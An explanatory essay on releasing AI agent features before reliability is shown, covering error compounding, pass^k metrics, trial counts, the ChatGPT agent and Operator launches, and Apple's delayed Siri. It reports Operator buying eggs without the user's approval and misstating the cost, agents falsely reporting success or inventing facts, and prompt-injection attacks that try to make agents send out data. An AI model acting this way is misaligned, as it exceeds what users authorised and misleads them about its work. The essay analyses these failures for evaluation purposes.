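# Releasing AI agent features before basic reliability is shown: capability claims and the evidence for them

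## Answers, actions and how reliability is shown

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or a user's accounts. Chatbots such as ChatGPT began by answering questions in text. Their developers have since added agentic features, which let the system take actions for the user, such as buying, sending, editing or deleting. Many of these systems still get some simple questions wrong, or complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Developers have handled this unreliability differently. OpenAI, for example, launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025, while Apple held back a new version of its assistant Siri over quality.

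A product has core reliability if it performs its basic functions dependably, for example by answering plain questions correctly and giving the same result when a user repeats a request. A capability claim is a developer's public statement about what its system can do, made in an announcement, advertisement, demonstration or score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Such a claim can be true while core reliability is poor, since an honest demonstration may show only that the system succeeded once.

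Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent". OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and choice of tools. Lassiter and Bent also cite work by Shome and colleagues in which users were unsure what agents could do and when a person had to take over. Some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

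### A wrong price and a wrong purchase

Suppose a user asks an assistant what a kettle costs, and it answers €30 when the shop charges €50. The user opens the shop's page, sees the real price and loses a minute. Now suppose the user tells an agent to buy the kettle if it costs less than €40. The agent makes the same mistake and places the order, and the shop charges the user's card. The user may first learn of the error from a bank statement. The user can return a kettle with some trouble, but may never recover a deleted file or the money spent on a non-refundable ticket.

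Answers differ from actions in that a person can check an answer before it has an effect. Answers can still do harm when people act on them unchecked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists medical misdiagnoses and mistakes in legal briefs among the documented results. It warns that an agent's failure can cause harm directly, with no chance for a person to step in. An agent can also let the user check first, for example by filling a shopping basket and waiting for approval before buying anything. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) credits this kind of review with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. It argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

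Approval steps can fail. Rabanser and colleagues cite a purchase that Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI, made without the user's confirmation. Users cannot rely on the agent's own report either. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent states at the end of a run from the outcome. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A false report of success is worse than no report because it removes the user's reason to check. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the international report, told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East in *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that autonomous agents must be far more reliable before deployment, because users otherwise cannot trust them with their credentials.

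### Errors over many steps

Most actions take several steps. Buying the kettle means finding the shop, picking the right model, reading the price, entering the address and paying. If each step succeeds with probability p regardless of how the other steps go, and a single failure makes the whole task fail, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. An agent with a 99% success rate per step would complete a 20-step task about 82% of the time, but at 95% per step that falls to about 36%.

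The same formula gives the length of task that an agent finishes half the time, ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 14 steps at 95% step accuracy and 69 at 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this formula to show that once step accuracy is high, small further gains greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts, as the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) at the software company Postman report a case where a model did better. They had 19 models carry out requests to simulated web services, either one subtask at a time or in chains of up to 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, so the formula predicts that it would pass about 35% of chains of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from grading, because a chain's grade depends on the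 last subtask and the earlier steps it needs, so some mistakes don't affect the grade. The rest seems to reflect a real tendency for models that handle the early parts of a chain to handle the later parts too, so that failures cluster.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that agents which make most individual tool calls correctly often fail the whole task. It suggests one reason is that most agents have little ability to notice and undo an early error, so long runs can fail more often than a constant error rate would imply. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. The 36% figure illustrates why small error rates matter in long tasks, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

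### What checking can repair

Adding a check can improve reliability more than using a better model. If an agent errs on 5% of its steps and a check catches nine in ten of those errors in time to fix them, the remaining error rate is 0.5% per step. The agent then completes all 20 steps of a task correctly about 90% of the time, more often than an unchecked agent that gets each step right 99% of the time.

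The calculation assumes that every error caught is also repaired. If only half are repaired, success over 20 steps falls to about 57%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the assumption. The study used a language model to read the full logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 60 of those, either no agent mentioned the evidence or one acknowledged it and carried on regardless. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. Because the sample contains only failures, it excludes any run that a check rescued, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often checks work. They do show that agents can notice a problem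 without repairing the error.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) is more encouraging. It describes completing a task of that length by splitting it into the smallest possible steps, so that a model handled only one at a time. This method requires a task that can be divided cleanly, and many errands for a user can't be divided that way.

The logs that Wang and colleagues studied contain some evidence that developers should make a system's answers dependable before letting it act, and some that tools and checks can make up for weak answers. Of the 95 failures, 25 began when an agent asserted a fact or result it had never observed, or passed a made-up value to a tool. This is much the same fault as a chatbot's invented answer, which suggests that answer quality affects how reliably an agent acts. But a rule barring unsourced facts from the agent's stored notes would probably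 have prevented many of these failures without any improvement in the model. Another 40 failures began when an agent had adequate information but made a bad decision, a weakness that a test of factual questions would not reveal.

An agent can also act correctly and still give a wrong answer. Wan and colleagues examined 219 failed runs on 20-subtask chains, excluding chains that no model could pass. In 169 of these runs, the agent put the simulated system into the correct final state but gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Nearly all of the 169 came from two of the simulated environments, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

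### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate conceals how results vary between attempts at one task. Researchers use two measures to bring this out:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

If an agent succeeds on 80% of independent attempts, its pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds) is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, while its pass^5 (the chance that all five succeed) is 0.8^5, or 33%. A developer could truthfully report either number for the same product.

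Pass@k comes from code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a good attempt and discard the rest. A shopping agent that succeeds on its fifth attempt may already have placed four wrong orders. For such tasks, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, which measures the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. Their benchmark has an agent serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. To estimate pass^k, they run each task n times, count the c successes, and calculate the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, C(c,k)/C(n,k), which they then average over tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

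That 25% is low, but it is far above the roughly 2% that the simple formula gives (0.61^8), because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the others again averages 80%, but its pass^5 is 54% instead of 33%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves more generally that when attempts share some underlying condition, pass^k is at least as high as the formula for independent attempts gives. The agent with the uneven record may be better for a user if somebody knows which half of the tasks it always completes.

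The gap between the two measures persists in newer systems. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. The agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once and about 36% every time. Rewriting the instructions to spell out what counted as success raised the share of tasks GPT-5 solved three times out of three from 45% to 58%, but the rewriting drew on the benchmark's grading script, which a real user would not have. Across the 19 models tested by Wan and colleagues, pass@5 ranged from 85% to 92% and pass^5 from 42% to 86%, so a buyer comparing only pass@5 would have seen little difference between models that differed greatly in consistency.

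*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only pass@1, the average success rate on one attempt, and too often base it on a single run.

### How many trials a claim needs

An agent that has never failed in testing may not have been tested enough to reveal its failures. If its true failure rate is f, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were higher than this, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

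| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At 95% confidence, five flawless demonstrations are compatible with an agent that fails almost half the time. If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. One failure in those 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the developer then needs about 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to claim 1%.

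These figures hold only for independent trials, and repeated runs of similar tasks are rarely independent. Wan and colleagues faced this problem when interpreting failures on chains that no model passed in 95 attempts. If the attempts were independent, 95 failures would put the chance of success below about 3%. But the attempts came from 19 models with five tries each. Counting models instead, Wan and colleagues could only put the chance that a model passes at least once in five tries below 14.6%. When they counted the roughly seven separate training families behind those models, the bound rose to 34.8%. Likewise, a developer who runs ten tasks 30 times each learns much less than one who runs 300 different tasks.

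Pan and colleagues add that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions and comes with evidence gathered under them. For a shopping agent, somebody has to decide whether buying the right item without permission counts as a failure. Conditions can matter more than they appear to. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that changing only the computing resources given to the test environment moved scores on a coding benchmark by six percentage points. Evidence also goes out of date when a developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool, so Pan and colleagues recommend testing the affected parts again.

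### Forms of release

Developers usually widen access in stages. The names vary between companies and carry no fixed standard of quality.

Staff first try the product on their own work. Anthropic initially developed its coding agent, Claude Code, by making quick changes in response to feedback from employees and outside users. It added formal tests later, starting with narrow areas such as file edits. The company also writes that it often builds features that work "well enough" today but are bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. That remark is about development, and the company can still hold such a feature back from customers until the model improves enough.

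In a research preview, a developer releases a product it says is unfinished, either to a limited group of users or with a warning. In a staged rollout, the developer opens the product to a growing share of users, often by country or subscription, and can stop if problems appear. General availability means that every eligible customer can use the product and that the developer offers it for ordinary work.

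The bound that error-free trials place on the error rate helps explain why agents are released in stages. Suppose an agent makes a serious error once in 1,000 tasks. A team that runs 300 internal trials has a 74% chance of seeing no such error. A rollout covering 10,000 tasks would produce about ten, and general availability at a million tasks a day would produce about a thousand daily. Wider release reveals rare failures that internal trials can miss, but those failures affect real users. Bengio and colleagues mention pilots in limited, sandboxed environments (closed off from real accounts and data) as a way to find failures earlier. Rabanser and colleagues, who propose twelve reliability metrics, suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves such a pilot.

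With a major release, developers often publish a system card, which reports the safety tests they ran on a model or product and the weaknesses they know of. They write the card themselves and choose which results to include. If a card gives a success rate without the number of runs, the definition of failure or the tools the agent had in the test, readers cannot tell how much reliability the developer has shown.

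## ChatGPT agent: a 2025 launch with lower scores on factual questions

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, grew out of a browser agent called Operator. OpenAI had released Operator that January as a research preview for subscribers to the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. Operator viewed pages in its own web browser as screenshots and responded by clicking and typing, so it could use websites that had no API. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* reported that OpenAI intended to extend it to the $20-a-month Plus plan in the following months.

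### Operator's scores and an unwanted purchase

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* called Operator's underlying model early and limited, but also claimed record results on WebArena and WebVoyager, two benchmarks of tasks on websites. *Computer Use Gains Momentum* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the model completed 87% of WebVoyager tasks and 38.1% of tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. Its OSWorld score was far above the 22% of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, but it still failed about three in five of the desktop tasks.

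Both scores measure how often the model finished a task, not whether it stayed within its authorised scope, meaning the actions that the user's request and the system's rules permit. Under one such rule, which Futurism quoted from the safety section of OpenAI's announcement, Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as submitting an order.

Within weeks Operator broke the rule. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, described the incident in a column that the NZ Herald republished. Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery and logged it into grocery delivery services so it could search, which also gave it access to the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a $20 minimum order. It moved on to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes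 later Fowler's phone showed an alert for a card payment.

Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag, for a total of $31.43. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists the same total and classes the purchase as made without the user's consent. Operator reported the cost to Fowler as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen hid some of the fees.

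OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other cases, but the company did not say how often this happened.

More accurate reading of prices might have prevented the wrong total and perhaps the poor choice of eggs, but not the order itself, which Operator placed although Fowler had asked only for a search. In a second test that week, Operator misread a price but took no unauthorised action. Fowler asked it to find a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one at $13 a month. The provider's page offered a plan costing $13 less than the current one, and Operator had missed the minus sign. Fowler caught the mistake before it cost anything because the price looked too low. When Fowler asked for the full price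 with taxes and fees, Operator gave the right total and also found, in the small print, that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

### The July launch and the question-answering scores

Six months after the preview, OpenAI offered these abilities to many more people through ChatGPT agent, which it opened to subscribers on the Pro, Plus and Team plans. The agent combined Operator's browser with deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web over many steps and writes a report. It also had a terminal for running code and could read a user's accounts, such as Google Drive. In the launch post, which AARP quotes, OpenAI said ChatGPT would ask permission before "taking actions with real-world consequences, like making a purchase". It also said it had trained the system to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers.

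The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which OpenAI published on launch day, reports that the agent did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model from the same family, on two question sets. SimpleQA has about four thousand short factual questions, and PersonQA has questions about people. o3 had web browsing switched on for the comparison.

| Test | Measure | ChatGPT agent | o3 with browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
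| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 4.3% | 2.4% |

The hallucination rate here appears to be the share of all questions that a system answered wrongly. On SimpleQA, accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 99.3% for the agent and 100% for o3, so both systems answered almost every question.

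If OpenAI ran all four thousand SimpleQA questions, the agent gave about 316 wrong answers and o3 about 184. That gap is roughly six times its standard error (the typical size of a difference due to chance), so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it.

OpenAI offered a different explanation. Its staff manually reviewed the agent's answers and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the answer key, such as where Wikipedia may be wrong. If the key is wrong, the agent loses credit for correcting the error while o3 gets credit for repeating it. OpenAI said it was considering changes to the test.

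The explanation could be right, and as few as 66 flawed questions, less than 2% of the total, could account for the gap between the agent and o3. Suppose the answer key is wrong on k questions where the agent gave the true answer and o3 gave the key's answer. Correcting the key removes k errors from the agent's count of 316 and adds k to o3's count of 184. The counts are equal when 316 − k = 184 + k, which gives k = 66, about a fifth of the errors counted against the agent.

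OpenAI published neither a count of the flawed questions nor a corrected score, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the number of flawed questions was closer to 66 or to 6. To find out, reviewers could take every question on which the agent and o3 received different grades and check both answers against primary sources, without knowing which system gave each answer. They would have to include the questions where o3 matched the answer key, because reviewing the agent's errors alone could only raise its score. They would also have to do the same for PersonQA, where the agent's error rate was also almost twice o3's and OpenAI did not explain the gap.

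### What browsing changed

OpenAI compared the agent with a browsing version of o3 because the agent can always use the web. The choice makes a large difference. OpenAI's April 2025 system card reported scores for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, without web access. On SimpleQA, o3 answered 51% of the questions wrongly and o4-mini 79%. On PersonQA, the rates were 33% and 48%. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o1, had error rates of 44% on SimpleQA and 16% on PersonQA, so both newer models did worse than o1 without the web.

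OpenAI's explanation in April was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more correct ones and more false ones. For o4-mini, it added that smaller models know less about the world. Both models were much better than o1 at using tools. They were OpenAI's first reasoning models that could use every tool in ChatGPT, including web search and a programming environment, which the company presented as a main advance.

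With browsing, o3's error rate on SimpleQA fell from 51% to 4.6%. These are the most useful figures for judging whether developers must make a model's answers reliable before they let it take actions. A rule against building agents on models with poor factual recall would have excluded o3 in April, even though the model could find nearly all of the answers with browsing, which agents use anyway.

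### The safeguards and their evidence

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask the user before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email, so that the user could catch a mistake. The main measure of this is confirmation recall, the share of actions requiring confirmation for which the agent asks. ChatGPT agent scored 91.0%. Earlier versions of Operator had scored 90.8% (built on GPT-4o) and 92.1% (built on o3), so the overall rate had hardly changed since the preview. OpenAI wrote that 91.0% understates the true rate, because a large fraction of the apparent failures were due to faults in the test.

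The results for critical actions were much better. The agent asked for confirmation every time before completing a financial transaction or changing who could open a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending high-stakes messages. If these scores carry over to real use, a purchase like Fowler's should have become rare. How rare is hard to estimate because OpenAI did not publish the number of trials. A perfect score over 100 trials is much weaker evidence than one over 3,000, and an error rate too low to show up in 100 trials could still lead to thousands of unwanted orders among millions of subscribers.

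OpenAI does report the number of trials for one result. Its staff manually tried eight tasks that carried a high risk of leaking sensitive data, and the agent leaked nothing. With no leaks in eight trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate is about 31%. That bound assumes the eight tasks were a random sample of risky tasks, but OpenAI chose them by hand, so the result is stronger evidence that the safeguard can work than that it usually works.

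OpenAI also turned on a watch mode for sensitive contexts, such as email and bank accounts, which pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. Fowler had left the computer when Operator placed its order, so watch mode on the shop's page might have stopped it, but OpenAI did not say whether a shop with a saved card counts as sensitive. OpenAI also restricted the terminal's network access and switched off ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about the user from earlier conversations. It disabled memory so that attackers could not use the agent to extract those facts through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or other content.

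The agent's results against prompt injection were mixed. When a page in the visual browser contained irrelevant instructions, the agent ignored them 95% of the time, up from 89% for the o3 version of Operator. In a harder test, where the attack tried to make the agent fetch sensitive data and send it out, the agent resisted 67% of the time, down from 75% for Operator. These scores are for the model alone, without the monitors and filters OpenAI ran on top of it.

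OpenAI also tested whether the agent refused high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. It refused 89.0% of the time, compared with 98% for Operator on o3 and 92% for Operator on GPT-4o. OpenAI told users in its launch post that it had trained ChatGPT to "actively refuse" bank transfers. This was true of the training, but a user could easily have taken it to mean that the agent would always refuse, which it did not do in OpenAI's own test.

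The lower scores on transfers and data theft seem more worrying than the lower score on factual questions. The answer key may account for some of the extra wrong answers to trivia, but OpenAI offered no comparable explanation for the other two declines.

### Whether good answers must come first

The argument for requiring good answers before releasing an agent is that an agent acts on what it treats as true. About a quarter of the failed runs Wang and colleagues studied began with a made-up fact or value.

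Approval steps do not remove the problem, because they also depend on correct answers. When an agent asks permission to spend money, the user often decides from the agent's own summary. Operator reported a total of $19.68 for an order that cost $31.43. If it had asked first and given that figure, Fowler might have approved the purchase based on a price more than a third below the actual total. A user who watches the browser can catch such an error, but then has to do part of the work the agent was supposed to do.

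The counterargument is that common tests of factual knowledge measure something an agent seldom needs. Closed-book tests, which give a model no access to sources, measure what it remembers from training. A shopping agent doesn't need to remember the price of eggs, because it can open the shop's page, and a coding agent can run a program to see whether it works. When o3 could look things up, its errors fell from 51% to 4.6%. Knowledge also has little bearing on restraint. An agent could answer every SimpleQA question correctly and still buy something when the user asked only for a price.

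Much of the disagreement depends on where an agent gets its information. Tools fill gaps in memory, but they do little for an agent that misreads a page, as Operator did with the minus sign. Nor do they help if the agent never uses them because it doesn't detect that its answer might be wrong. A useful test would therefore give the agent its real tools, ask about the things it will act on, and record how often it states something false when it could have checked or asked. OpenAI's SimpleQA run with browsing did give the agent real tools, but trivia questions with fixed answers are easier than finding today's delivery fee on a cluttered checkout page.

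#### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI researchers Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, argues that models state falsehoods instead of admitting ignorance partly because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing, however small p is. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up training them to guess when they are unsure.

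They propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. OpenAI illustrated the effect of guessing with two of its small models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly, slightly more than the 22% for a GPT-5 model. But o4-mini answered about three-quarters of them wrongly, compared with 26% for the GPT-5 model, which declined to answer about half.

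The argument also applies to agents, for which the equivalent of "I don't know" is to stop and ask. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks gives an agent no credit for asking, so it favours one that continues without asking. How sure an agent should be before it acts also depends on the action. It might reasonably put an item in a basket when it is 60% sure the user wants it, but it should be far surer before it pays. This requires calibration, meaning that the agent's confidence matches its actual success rate, which Rabanser and colleagues have measured.

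### Do the same models lead on facts and on tasks?

If models had to answer well before they could act well, the models that do best on factual questions should also do best on agent tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs both kinds of benchmark on many of the same systems. Its factual test covers 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions, and the company later removed those that had become too easy.

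Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives three scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and does not penalise refusals, which reduces the incentive to guess. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals.

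That last definition differs from the one in OpenAI's system card. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 has a hallucination rate of 10% by OpenAI's method and 50% by Artificial Analysis's. A second model that gets 40 right and 10 wrong and declines 50 also has a rate of 10% by the first method, but only 17% by the second, although it answers half as many questions correctly. The rate also depends on the questions asked and the tools available to the model. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post first gave 4.2%, then 2% later the same day.

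Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* tests agents on 91 tasks within four simulated office projects. The agent must find the relevant information among thousands of files and produce documents such as spreadsheets and memos. Graders apply pass-or-fail checks and compare the work of different models. The results are combined into an Elo score, a rating in which higher is better.

The two rankings only partly match. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the factual test on both net score (67) and accuracy (79%). It came third on the agent tasks with 1,781 points, behind two other Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1,811) and Claude Opus 5.5 (1,796). Of their two leads over Fable 5.2, only Sonnet 5.5's is larger than the margins of error.

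The models rank very differently by hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at 4% each, but neither appears among the 15 highest entries for agent tasks. Artificial Analysis may not have listed them there, so their absence doesn't prove that they scored lower. LFM3-1.7B was third, at 8%. Its name indicates that it has only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It probably achieves a low rate by declining to answer most questions when it doesn't know the answer, which is good but doesn't make it capable of running an office project.

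A new version of a model can also evidently improve a good deal at office work without its unaided answers becoming more reliable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 122 points higher than Fable 5 on the agent tasks, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The rise is smaller by OpenAI's method, which counts wrong answers as a share of all questions. That share went from about 22% to about 24%, because Fable 5.1 also got more questions right. The net score did not change.

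Claude Opus 5 is another counterexample. It had less factual knowledge than Fable 5 and a hallucination rate 14 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, but it beat Fable 5 by 146 points on AA-Briefcase, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*.

In other cases, factual reliability and agent skills improved together. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, while its AA-Briefcase score rose by about 90 points. However, its score on GDPval-AA, another benchmark of professional work, fell by about 45 points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's higher overall score to both fewer hallucinations and stronger agent skills. These joint gains are weak evidence that one improvement causes the other, because new models usually have more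 training and better methods overall.

Overall rankings are a poor guide because they mix agent ability with factual reliability. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported that Carbon had narrowly beaten Opus 5.5 and was also the model least likely to hallucinate. But Artificial Analysis's main index includes the factual test. According to Raschka (2026), accuracy on that test makes up 10% of the index and the hallucination rate makes up 5%. A model that cuts its hallucination rate from 50% to 4% gains 2.3 points on the index without getting better at any agent task, which is enough to change which of two closely scored models ranks higher.

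These results are evidence against a simple rule that a model must first score well on factual recall. They are weaker evidence about buying, sending and deleting, because AA-Briefcase grades documents and does not penalise an agent for taking actions it should not have taken. A lead on either benchmark also does not mean that an agent is ready to work alone. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including Fable 5.2, the leader on factual questions, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

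## Siri and Alexa+: assistants held back over quality

Apple and Amazon each announced an assistant that would act for its user, then held it back for more than a year, whereas OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with weaknesses that its own tests had shown. Apple's Siri, on its phones, and Amazon's Alexa, on its Echo speakers, were already widely used to set timers, play music and switch lights on and off. The new versions would run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, so that people could phrase requests freely and ask for tasks with several steps.

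### What Apple announced and advertised

At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple (2024) introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that included a new Siri. The new Siri would draw on the user's messages, emails and other data, which Apple calls personal context, and take hundreds of new actions inside apps.

One of Apple's examples was the question "When is Mom's flight landing?" To answer it, Siri would have to find the flight in the user's data and check it against live flight tracking. Another was a request to send Saturday's barbecue photos to a friend, Malia. A mistake with the second request is harder to undo, because the wrong person may have the photos before the user notices.

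Apple promised the first features as a beta that autumn and others "over the course of the next year". It described most of the new Siri's abilities in the future tense, but wrote in one picture caption that Siri "can now take hundreds of new actions in and across apps". Nobody outside Apple could try the rebuilt assistant until June 2026.

Apple began selling the iPhone 16 in September 2024 and advertised the new Siri. ACS, an Australian professional body for computing, reports that the advertisements featured the actor Bella Ramsey and that Apple marketed the phones as "built for Apple Intelligence". According to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026), the Siri advertisements ran for several months before Apple withdrew them.

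Accounts differ on how much of the product existed by then. Nover, in *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises*, cites a Bloomberg report that Apple had only a "barely working prototype" when it began promoting Apple Intelligence that autumn. Apple executives later said the June demonstration had shown real, working software. Both accounts could be true, since a prototype can handle the requests in a demonstration but fail on many others.

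### The delay and the reported success rates

On March 7, 2025, Apple said the new Siri features would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them in the coming year. Its short statement did not mention quality.

The first figures leaked a week after the statement, when Bloomberg reported that Robby Walker, a senior director working on Siri, had told staff at an internal meeting that the features worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time. Apple did not publish these numbers, and the report did not explain what counted as working properly. The figures therefore don't separate minor failures, such as saying it can't find the photos, from potentially damaging ones, such as sending the wrong photos. Even at 80%, the failures would have been noticeable in daily use. Someone who made five independent requests a day would see all five succeed on about one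 day in three at that rate, and on about one day in eight at two-thirds.

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave Apple's explanation to TechRadar in June 2025. He said Apple had planned two versions of the underlying architecture. The first was working in time for the 2024 conference, and Apple was confident it could release it by December, or by spring at the latest. Engineers then spent months trying to make it work across more apps and more kinds of request. They concluded that its limits would keep it below the quality customers expected, so Apple moved to the second architecture.

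Bloomberg later reported that Federighi, at a staff meeting in August 2025, described the first design as a hybrid, with one system for existing commands such as timers and another, based on language models, for the new requests. Unnamed employees had earlier told Bloomberg that fixing one fault in the combined system tended to cause others.

According to both Apple's public explanation and the leaked figures, the software worked some of the time, but not often enough. OpenAI had released Operator about six weeks before Apple announced its delay, even though Operator's model failed most of the desktop tasks in OpenAI's tests. The two companies' results aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. The audiences also differed, because Operator's subscribers knew they were trying a preview, while Siri comes with the phone and many of its users have never chosen to test software.

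### The "available now" review and the lawsuit

The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, reviewed Apple's descriptions of the new features. Apple's website had listed a group of Apple Intelligence features under the label "available now", although some reached users only through software updates after the iPhone 16 went on sale. In April 2025 the division recommended that Apple "modify or discontinue" claims about availability (quoted by ACS). Apple disagreed with the findings on features that had since arrived, but said it would follow the recommendations. ACS reports that Apple had already stopped using the label early that year.

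The review concerned whether customers could use a feature at all. If Apple had shipped the 2025 version of Siri on time, "available now" would have been accurate even if one request in three failed.

Peter Landsheft sued Apple in a federal court in California on March 19, 2025, twelve days after the company announced the delay, and seven similar cases were later joined to his. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) lists false advertising, fraud and breach of contract among the original claims. According to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026), the buyers argued that Apple had misled them into paying more for their phones.

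In September 2025 Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued, among other things, that the buyers had not alleged that they relied on any misstatement when they bought their phones. This argument could succeed even if the advertising was wrong. Apple also said it had delivered more than 20 other Apple Intelligence features and expected to add the Siri features at no extra cost.

The two sides held three mediation sessions and signed a settlement on May 5, 2026. Apple agreed to pay $250 million and denied any wrongdoing, so the case produced no finding on whether the advertisements were misleading. In the agreement, both sides state that the evidence they exchanged confirmed the "existence, development, and marketing" of the features. This suggests that Apple did not make the features up, but it does not show how well they worked in 2024.

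The settlement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 15 Pro or any iPhone 16 model between June 10, 2024, the day of the conference announcement, and March 29, 2025. The iPhone 16 went on sale three months after the announcement, so someone who bought an iPhone 15 Pro in the summer of 2024 is covered even if they never saw an iPhone 16 advertisement.

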